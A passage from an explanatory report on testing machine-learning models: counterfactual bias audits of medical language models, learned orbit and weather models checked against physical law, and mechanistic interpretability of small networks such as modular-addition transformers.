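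The COVID-19 models that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined also did much worse at other hospitals. They had an even stronger cue, because the collection an image came from revealed the diagnosis. The team made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the models. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three worked, these highlighted left/right markers, image corners and the edge of the diaphragm as well as, or instead of, the lungs. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds that the team audited hundreds of slightly different models, so the fault was not limited to one training run. Janizek warned that such a system can appear to behave well on a few images, and that the problem becomes clear only over many.

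Cutting out the visible cue does not necessarily solve the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models trained on images cropped to the lungs could still exploit differences between the data sources, even though cropping removed the corner markers and much of the difference in posture. One possible reason is that a COVID-19 ward may have its own X-ray machine that leaves a recognisable signature in every picture.

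By 2026, researchers could use image generators to edit the image directly, as Cooke, Jung and colleagues did with RoentMod. This lets them test one finding at a time on the same patient, which they cannot do by testing the model at another hospital. However, the reliability of the test depends on the quality of the generated image.

### Paired prompts for language models

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, and researchers now test language models with large numbers of paired prompts. *DeVisE* (2025) contains 166,731 altered hospital admission notes, each differing from an original in one respect. Some have a different blood pressure, heart rate or oxygen level, drawn from five bands of severity, and a sound model should respond to these changes. Others have a different patient age, sex or ethnicity, which should affect only some predictions.

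Sometimes arithmetic gives the correct answer to the changed input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asks a model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would change the answer, then answer the new version. In one successful example, the model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, and the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed example, it changed a man to a woman and the answer stayed the same. An automated judge had given that edit full marks for plausibility, so a realistic edit may still be useless as a test.

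Invariance tests usually add or swap a detail. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to an emergency case, saying, for example, that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. If the urgency rating changes, this suggests that the model reacts to language or insurance.

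Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why that conclusion may be premature. They took 919 patient descriptions from a set of medical exam questions and swapped the patient's gender. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1 per cent of cases, a difference of about seven patients. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore be sensitivity to any change in the text.

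The underlying difficulty is that nobody can change a fact in a prompt without also changing words. The edit therefore bundles two treatments, the new fact and the new wording. Yang and colleagues separate them with a control. For each prompt *p*, they make a version *p*′ with the targeted change and a version *p*″ that a language model has paraphrased, altering about the same share of the text. They then compute

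Δ = *d*(*p*, *p*′) − *d*(*p*, *p*″)

where *d* measures how far apart the model's probabilities for the possible answers are under two prompts. If the average Δ is reliably above zero, the fact matters more than rewording does. Working with probabilities also catches changes that leave the answer alone, such as a fall from 95 to 85 per cent in the probability of "yes".

An earlier finding mostly disappeared with this control. Researchers using the MedPerturb benchmark had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than doctors' decisions. When Yang and colleagues reran the analysis against their baselines, 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six if each test used the usual 5 per cent threshold. In another study, of pain treatment, harmless edits produced effects matching four of the five significant demographic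 effects.

Even with the control, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias with a consistent direction when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The consistent direction is useful evidence because random sensitivity should push answers both ways and roughly cancel out. The loan-officer experiment of Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues also found a shift in one direction, towards applicants from minority religions. Random sensitivity is therefore a less likely explanation there, though they did not compare their edits with length-matched paraphrases.

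A model that changes one in seven medical answers after a harmless rewording has also failed an invariance test, for wording rather than gender. The difference matters to an auditor looking for discrimination, but a diagnosis that depends on phrasing is not much better for the patient than one that depends on gender.

Models pass some invariance tests. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should get treatment, then received an extra sentence and chose again. When the sentence stated only whether each patient's case number was odd or even, no model's choices shifted systematically. The models also saw the original scenario repeated word for word, which shows how much their answers vary when nothing changes.

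Other models do respond to irrelevant details, sometimes indirectly. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed the entries about skin and rashes from descriptions of patients with a hernia. This could move a model from skin and allergy diagnoses back towards hernia. The irrelevant entries had strengthened a rival diagnosis, so a tester who recorded only the probability of hernia would have seen an effect but misunderstood it.

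Legal judgments are harder to test because there is often no agreed correct answer. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) instead compares the answers of models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human studies of what counts as reasonable. It gives different versions of a scenario to separate sessions of a model, in the way a randomised trial assigns participants to groups, so the model cannot adjust its answer to match what it said about another version. Agreement with people is a weaker standard than a written rule, since people's judgments can also respond to things the law requires them to ignore.

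### Where input tests go wrong

A tester has to know the causal structure fairly well to interpret the result. In the welfare rule, sex matters only from age 60 to 64. If a tester swapped the sex of claimants of random ages, about one in twenty would fall in that range, and the correct answer would change only for those who also met the other five conditions. Even a sound network would therefore seem to ignore sex. In the pneumonia records, a tester who added asthma to a patient's record would have seen the predicted risk fall, but would have needed medical knowledge to recognise this as a fault.

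Experts can also disagree about the right response, which depends on what the model is for. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) takes 284 questions about what clinical trials show and replaces the treatment, in both the question and the evidence, with an invented word, another medical treatment, something non-medical or something toxic. If the model's task is to report what the supplied trials found, its answer should stay the same, but if it is advising a doctor, its answer should express doubt about a favourable trial of a poison.

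Altered inputs may describe situations that never occur. *DeVisE* changes one vital sign and leaves the rest of the note unchanged, so a note could report a dangerously low oxygen level but still describe the patient as breathing comfortably. In a real patient, other signs would usually change too. If the model's answer barely changes, the model may be giving the oxygen level too little weight, or it may be relying on the rest of the note, as a doctor who suspected a typing error might.

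When factors are correlated, a tester who changes one has to choose which others to hold fixed. Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 600 towards debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.20. To test the effect of income, the tester could raise it to 4,000 and keep the payments at 600, which lowers the ratio to 0.15. Or the tester could raise income to 4,000 and keep the ratio at 0.20, which raises the payments to 800. A sound model may respond differently to these two changes, so the bank has to decide which one it means by "the effect of income" before it runs the test.

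Passing a check is also evidence only about the factors that someone changed. The welfare data has 64 inputs, which can be changed one at a time or in 2,016 pairs, and the age and distance conditions each depend on a pair. Ordinary prose has no fixed list of inputs, so a tester can check religion, gender and insurance but never think of the order in which the symptoms appear.

### Cost and coverage on frontier systems

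One important advantage of these tests for frontier systems is that they need no access to the model's internals. Anyone who can send prompts can run them, including a regulator, a university, or a bank that has bought a model without its code. A larger model makes each query more expensive, but it doesn't make the method harder to apply.

Small effects take many queries to detect. A standard calculation, treating the two sets of answers as independent, calls for about 30,000 patient descriptions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between 14.9 and 14.1 per cent in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Each description needs an original, a gender-swapped and a paraphrased version, so testing one factor in one model takes about 90,000 queries. A large organisation could afford that, but not for hundreds of factors. Comparing probabilities needs far fewer cases, but not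 every supplier provides the probabilities, and estimating them by asking the same question many times uses up much of the saving. The results can also go out of date when the supplier updates the model.

Good test cases are harder to produce than queries to the model. A language model can write thousands of edits in an hour, but someone who knows the field must still decide how each edit should affect the answer and check that it changed nothing else in the input. In *DeVisE*, people checked the notes by hand because the language model that located the vital signs made mistakes in about 5 per cent of them.

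Even a well-designed test does not show how the model arrived at its response. A tester of the fifty-input loan network could change the branch where a person applied and see the score change. The network might be using the branch to infer the postcode, or it might have learned something about the branch itself, such as lax paperwork. To find out which, the tester would need either more carefully chosen inputs or interventions on the network's internal parts.

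## Learned models of orbits and weather compared with physical law

A tester who edits a loan application or a hospital note often has to argue about how the model should respond. In physics, an equation gives the right response and its exact size. Researchers have therefore used planets and weather to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned the underlying theory.

Planets are a simpler case than weather, and two theories describe how they move. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and the tides. A network that predicts orbits accurately might be using either theory or some other pattern that happens to work.

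### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a trained network has learned a theory by examining how it learns something new. Any learner has to fill in the gaps between its examples, and its inductive bias is its tendency to fill them one way rather than another. A network that has learned Newton's theory should fill them in ways the theory allows.

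One of their toy problems shows how the test works. A counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each move takes it left, right or nowhere. A network trains on long lists of moves until it can predict a legal next move. In theory, only the counter's current square matters. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square, so a network that follows the theory should treat them alike. The probe has five steps:

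1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 lists of moves and give each one the label of the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Have the copy label lists of moves that were not among the examples.
5. Repeat with new random labels, starting from the original network each time, until there are 100 copies.

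The researchers then compare pairs of lists across the copies. Two lists that end on the same square should always get the same label, and two that end on different squares should often get different labels. Each kind of pair gets its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Both scores are necessary, because a network that gave every list the same label would score 1 on the first.

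A transformer trained on the five-square game always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart. A transformer trained on the board game Othello predicted legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. It mixed up two boards more often when they allowed the same next moves. Apparently it represented just enough of the board to predict a legal move, which was all it was trained to do.

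A network with a low score can still have learned something useful. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same probe, as well as or better than the trained one. But the trained one was much better at learning facts about the board. After further training on which colour had more pieces, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one.

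### Accurate orbits, five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the symbols that a transformer reads. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

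In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine all their later motion. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 examples whose outputs were a simple function of those quantities. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a model that receives the true quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different situations and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

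They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity itself. Newton's law gives it as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To see what law the network's predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not include distance at all. The same software recovered Newton's law all five times from an oracle that estimated each force from the two most similar known cases.

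Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this because the software always returns one, so erratic predictions could easily yield unrelated formulas for different random samples. The network's failure to learn the force is stronger evidence. Even after learning to predict positions almost perfectly, it did not learn a simple law from data that were sufficient for the oracle.

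They also ran a smaller test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt described the planet and sun but called the forces "outcomes". In the printed example, the planet moves from 27.0 to 25.6 units from the sun, so under Newton's law the force should rise by about 11 per cent. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so it is more likely that they did not apply it to numbers that weren't labelled as forces. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the result may not hold for current ones.

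The researchers did not run the full probe on these models because they could not fine-tune the models and repeating the test on many datasets would have cost too much. A developer could run it on its own frontier system. But the probe also requires a theory that specifies exactly which situations count as the same, and few subjects that people ask language models about have one.

### Kepler in one network, Newton in another

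*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the design of the network and its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers that starts out random, so the lists for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than the lists for distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

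Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had only partly learned how its coordinate bins are arranged in space. They tried to recover each coordinate from the numbers the network used to represent its bin. The best fit had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way appeared as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network with such a distorted map of space has little chance of learning the law of gravity.

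Using fewer bins makes the map easier to learn. In small experiments on a simple wave, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins cuts this error by about 60 per cent, and doubling the data cuts it by about 55 per cent. Wide bins make the predictions less precise, however, so the researchers also tried giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. This had worked worse in the original study. Small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs, and adding random noise to the training positions taught the network to recover from them.

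Even then, the network did not settle on Newton's theory until the researchers shortened its context window, the number of past positions it can use. With a window of 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), but with a window of two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

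A standard approximation for moving objects suggests why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two positions supply the first two terms, so the network only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it, as Kepler did.

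These results undercut the idea that a transformer trained only to predict positions cannot learn Newtonian forces. They also show that a network that fails a test for Newton's theory may be following another sound theory. The original network may not have been doing so, since Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks they had trained themselves. The new results strengthen the original warning about accuracy. The long-window networks predicted positions better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose the most accurate network would have chosen one that followed Kepler's theory rather than Newton's.

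The reply makes an important simplification by giving every simulated sun the same mass, so the pull on a planet depends only on distance. The suns' masses varied in the original data, and a sun's mass cannot be determined from two positions, so a window that short would probably not have been enough. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they showed that the force can be read from the network's activations but not that the network would use it in a new task.

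### Weather models that predict the past

Learned weather models usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. Learned models now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many standard measures of accuracy, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

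Learned weather models also lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow so quickly from the smallest scales upward that detailed forecasts fail after a limited time, however small the initial error. Smaller disturbances grow faster at first in a physics-based model, but in the learned models tested so far, small disturbances generally grow at the same modest rate whatever their size.

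In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ERA5 with the inputs and targets swapped, so that it predicted earlier weather from later weather. It remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the ordinary version. Physics suggests that such backward prediction should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, much as stirring spreads milk through coffee. Running the equations backwards reverses the smoothing, so even the smallest errors grow very quickly.

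The researchers trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this by training networks of the same design on different amounts of detail from Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast well, could run backwards and lacked the butterfly effect. Those given all the variables at every time step behaved much more like the real system. Small disturbances grew rapidly and backward runs blew up, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

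Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of fast motions on slow ones. It doesn't predict the fast motions, so it avoids the errors that grow from them.

Pangu-Weather, a leading learned model, shows the same trade-off. Its four separate networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When researchers ran each one alone, the skilful range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, but the growth of small disturbances came closer to that in a physics-based model. The researchers do not call this the true butterfly effect, partly because the 1-hour network's forecasts eventually varied more at the smallest scales than is physically possible.

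Some of the lost skill may simply come from errors added at each prediction. The 1-hour network makes 48 predictions in a row to cover two days, while the 24-hour network makes only nine to cover nine days. But short steps alone do not seem to produce the butterfly effect. In the simplified atmosphere, networks that received only the slow variables lacked it even at the shortest time step.

### Why conservation laws are not enough

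Another way to test a weather model is to check whether it conserves mass and energy. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) did this for a year of ten-day forecasts. Compared with the ERA5 reanalysis, GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, added about 0.18 per cent to the atmosphere's water each day, while Pangu-Weather lost 0.27 per cent. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components, gained only 0.02 per cent. But the physics-based model of the European weather centre (ECMWF) also lost 0.10 per cent a day, and its total energy drifted more than GraphCast's. A small drift is therefore poor evidence that a model uses physical laws.

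A model can also match a physical balance too closely. In hydrostatic balance, the upward push of air pressure offsets the weight of the air. ERA5 departs slightly from this balance, but the learned models departed less, and GraphCast's forecasts moved closer to perfect balance as they went further ahead. Kasteleyn and colleagues think this is because the models smooth away fine detail. By day ten, GraphCast had lost more than half of the wind energy at scales just below about 1,100 kilometres. Scoring models on perfect balance would reward this smoothing, so the researchers score them on how closely they match ERA5's imbalance. This standard is also imperfect, because most of that imbalance comes from how ERA5's makers processed the data.

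Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, give a more general reason why conservation is not enough. Consider a weight bouncing on a spring. In suitable units, its position *q* and momentum *p* trace a circle, and its energy, ½(*q*² + *p*²), stays constant. Suppose a learned model traces the same circle 10 per cent too fast. It conserves energy, but after five real bounces it has completed five and a half, so it puts the weight at the wrong end of its travel. A test of energy would miss this error. A second model might have the right timing but gradually lose energy, which a test of timing would miss.

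Each conservation law rules out some wrong models, but many others can remain. A complete set of physical laws would leave only the right model, but in practice researchers can test only some of the laws, at limited resolution.

Real forecasts have a similar problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, studied how the wind's kinetic energy moves between small and large weather systems in four models that each produce many possible forecasts at once. The three purely learned models, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not move it correctly between scales. In the physics-based comparison model, small-scale energy fell over several days as it passed to larger scales, but in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, small-scale energy built up. The fourth model, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, moved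 energy in the right direction but had too little of it at small scales.

This study used a single starting date. Some of the fall in the physics-based model may also reflect noise in its starting conditions, which differed from those of the learned models. Still, a test that measured only the energy at each scale would not have revealed the difference.

Lassen and colleagues propose testing sequences of events as well. They searched 46 winters of ERA5 for conditions that predict changes in the air circulation around the Arctic, and kept 672 relationships that held across winters. They then checked whether three learned models reproduced them. FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every stage of the forecast, but Pangu-Weather reproduced the relationships best from day four onward. Pangu-Weather's average error on the circulation index over days six to ten was 0.09, compared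 with 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast.

These relationships are predictive and may not be causal. Some also depend on weeks of earlier weather that the models do not receive, so a mismatch could come from missing information rather than faulty dynamics.

### Correcting one variable

An intervention can test the links between variables more directly. Warm air expands and raises the pressure surfaces above it, and slopes in those surfaces drive the wind. If a model has learned these links, correcting its temperatures should also improve its winds.

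Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran four learned models for 30 days, until their forecasts had drifted far from the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced each model's temperatures with reference values every six hours, without correcting the winds. Forecasts of east–west winds improved by 42 per cent in Prithvi WxC, 39 per cent in Aurora and 18 per cent in FourCastNet V2. GraphCast's wind forecasts improved by about 15 per cent at the middle and high northern latitudes tested but got worse near the equator.

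Correcting the temperature at all 37 of GraphCast's levels made the model unstable. It eventually produced winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the top 11 levels stopped this, and the GraphCast wind results above come from that restricted version.

Diggikar and colleagues interpret improvements in the winds as evidence of genuine physical coupling, but a network that had learned only the correlation between temperature and wind could also correct its winds. That correlation is present in the training data because physics links the two in the real atmosphere. The failures are also ambiguous, because true temperatures combined with winds that have drifted for a month may be unlike anything in the training data, and GraphCast's public software supports only ten-day forecasts. The study made one run per model from one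 starting date, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

### Which departures matter

A validator may therefore have to choose between a model that predicts better and one that agrees better with theory. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect and follows physics less closely than the 1-hour version, but it is far more useful for forecasting next week's weather.

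Forecasters already accept some departures from physics. Many physics-based models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and barely affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the small, fast motions missing from ERA5, by contrast, are important to weather and climate. Whether their absence is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

Forecasters can estimate how uncertain a forecast is by running a model many times from slightly different starting states and measuring how far the results spread. If the butterfly effect is missing and small disturbances grow too slowly, the results may agree too closely and make forecasters overconfident, even if each forecast is accurate.

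The length of the forecast matters as well. GraphCast adds about half a per cent to the atmosphere's water over three days, which may be harmless. If the drift continued at that rate for a year, the atmosphere would gain about two-thirds of its original water, and the model would be useless for studying climate.

A validator should therefore start with the model's intended use and work out which physical relationships that use depends on. For a daily forecast, errors in pressure, temperature and rain matter most, and observations soon reveal them. Agreement with theory matters more for a projection of the climate in 2080, because nobody can wait for the outcome and greenhouse gases may push the atmosphere outside the conditions in the training data. The requirement is stricter still for a scientist who wants to discover a law of nature. A network that predicts the planets accurately by fitting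 perfect ellipses does not meet it, because the network has not learned Newton's law of gravity.

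## Small networks whose full algorithm has been recovered

Researchers who examined the orbit networks could tell whether the activations encoded an ellipse or a force, but not how the networks computed the next position step by step. In a few much simpler networks, researchers have worked out the full step-by-step computation. This is the goal of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it.

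### Addition on a circle

The best-known example is a network that does modular addition. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

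The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. Imagine the numbers placed around a circle, with the same turn between each number and the next. To add 60 to 70, start at the angle for 70 and turn by the angle for 60. Full turns make no difference to the final position, just as multiples of 113 make no difference to the remainder. The network uses five such circles with different step sizes. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step turns by *k* × 360/113 degrees. For inputs at angles *A* and *B*, the computation goes as follows:

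1. Look up the sine and cosine of *A* and of *B*.
2. Combine them with the school identities cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.
3. For each possible answer, at angle *C*, compute cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *C* matches the sum.
4. Add up the scores from the five circles and choose the answer with the highest total.

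An example is 70 + 60 at frequency 14, where each step turns by about 44.6 degrees. After subtracting full turns, 70 sits at 242.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The number 17 also sits at 38.2 degrees, so it scores 1. But 25 sits at 35.0 degrees and scores 0.998, so this circle alone barely separates the two. At frequency 35, the number 25 scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score about 1.4.

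Nanda and colleagues checked this account with ablations, which remove or replace part of a computation, and measured the effect on the loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons in the network's feed-forward layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.

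The account also implies that only ten patterns of activity in that layer matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than guessing.

Knowing the algorithm let the researchers see progress that didn't show up in test scores. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss on unseen sums hardly improved, but ablations showed the network gradually shifting from memorisation to the circle method. Test accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

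The explanation of this network is useful because it shows what a complete account looks like and how to test one. It isn't needed to trust the network's answers, since a computer can check all 12,769 sums almost instantly.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network can do modular addition another way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the method above, which they call the Clock. The other, which always gave both numbers the same attention, also placed the numbers on circles but then averaged the two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines.

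The midpoint of the two points lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on the sum. The lines for the possible answers divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. For one circle, the two methods give these scores:

- Clock: cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)
- Pizza: |cos((*A* − *B*)/2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*)

The extra factor makes the Pizza weak when the inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, while the Clock network got every sum right with three. The Pizza formula explained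 about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's single-circle scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Small changes in width or attention strength could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once. A validator therefore cannot assume that an explanation of one network holds for another trained on the same task.

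*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind the different solutions. That may be right, but a validator would still want to know about the Pizza's weakness with opposite numbers, which the Clock does not share.

### Causal abstraction and the interchange test

Ablation shows that a part matters. A more demanding test replaces an internal value with a different one and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. This test is based on causal abstraction, a formal relation that holds when interventions on a network's parts match interventions on a simpler algorithm. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the central insight is that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behaviour, so changing an internal value in one has the same effect as the corresponding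 change in the other.

A claim that a network implements a particular algorithm needs an alignment between the two. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that an alignment specifies which parts of the network hold each of the algorithm's variables and how to translate those parts' activations into the variable's values.

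Suppose a network reads four letters and answers "yes" if the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. A proposed algorithm computes *L*, whether the first two letters are equal, and *R*, whether the last two are equal, then answers "yes" if *L* and *R* agree. The tester picks a base input, AABC, and a source input, DEFF:

1. For AABC, *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is "no".
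2. For DEFF, *L* is false.
3. Copying *L* from the source into the base makes both variables false, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".
4. The tester runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold *L* from the DEFF run into the AABC run. The network passes if its answer also becomes "yes".

Repeating this for many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

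accuracy = (pairs where the network's output after the copy equals the algorithm's output after the copy) / (all pairs tested)

If the network gives the predicted answer for 190 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 0.95. The baseline is 0.5 if *L* is true half the time, because half of all random pairs then have the same *L* in both runs and the answer should not change. For those pairs, the network would give the predicted answer even if the copied activations had no effect on the output.

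### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a recovered algorithm to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

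The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and it copies whatever it attends to. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, it gives 41 about 77 per cent of its attention and 40 nearly all the rest, so it outputs 41.

One can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, without understanding how it works. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. To shorten it further, they treated the attention as depending only on the size of each number and assumed the worst case for whatever this left out.

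| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same throughout the table. The guarantees get weaker further down because a short proof uses the worst possible values for the parts of the network it does not describe, and the real network performs much better than that.

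The last two rows show how better understanding can strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The weaker proof takes the worst case of two parts of the calculation separately, even if those cases need different values of the same number. One part depends mostly on that number, so the refined proof can treat the two parts largely together, which doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone.

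These proofs partly address Watson's complaint that explanations come without error rates. A mistaken explanation produces a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the calculation gives a valid minimum for any network of this design. The strength of the guarantee is therefore a measure of how good the explanation is.

The method may not work well for deeper networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified four of the network's matrices separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But they didn't know how these errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. A frontier system has many more layers in which such errors could build up.

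### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation of the same network can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic. One is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not".

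Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also used interchange tests to check two candidate algorithms against the network. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy.

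Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, though the improvement levelled off after four tasks.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so the tests have few chances to distinguish between explanations. The circuit test is also fairly lenient, since it checks only whether part of the network could perform the task alone, and a network with spare capacity may contain many such parts. Nanda and colleagues also showed that their network failed without the part they had identified, which rules out more alternatives. But the interchange test, which is stricter than the circuit test, still left 159 candidates.

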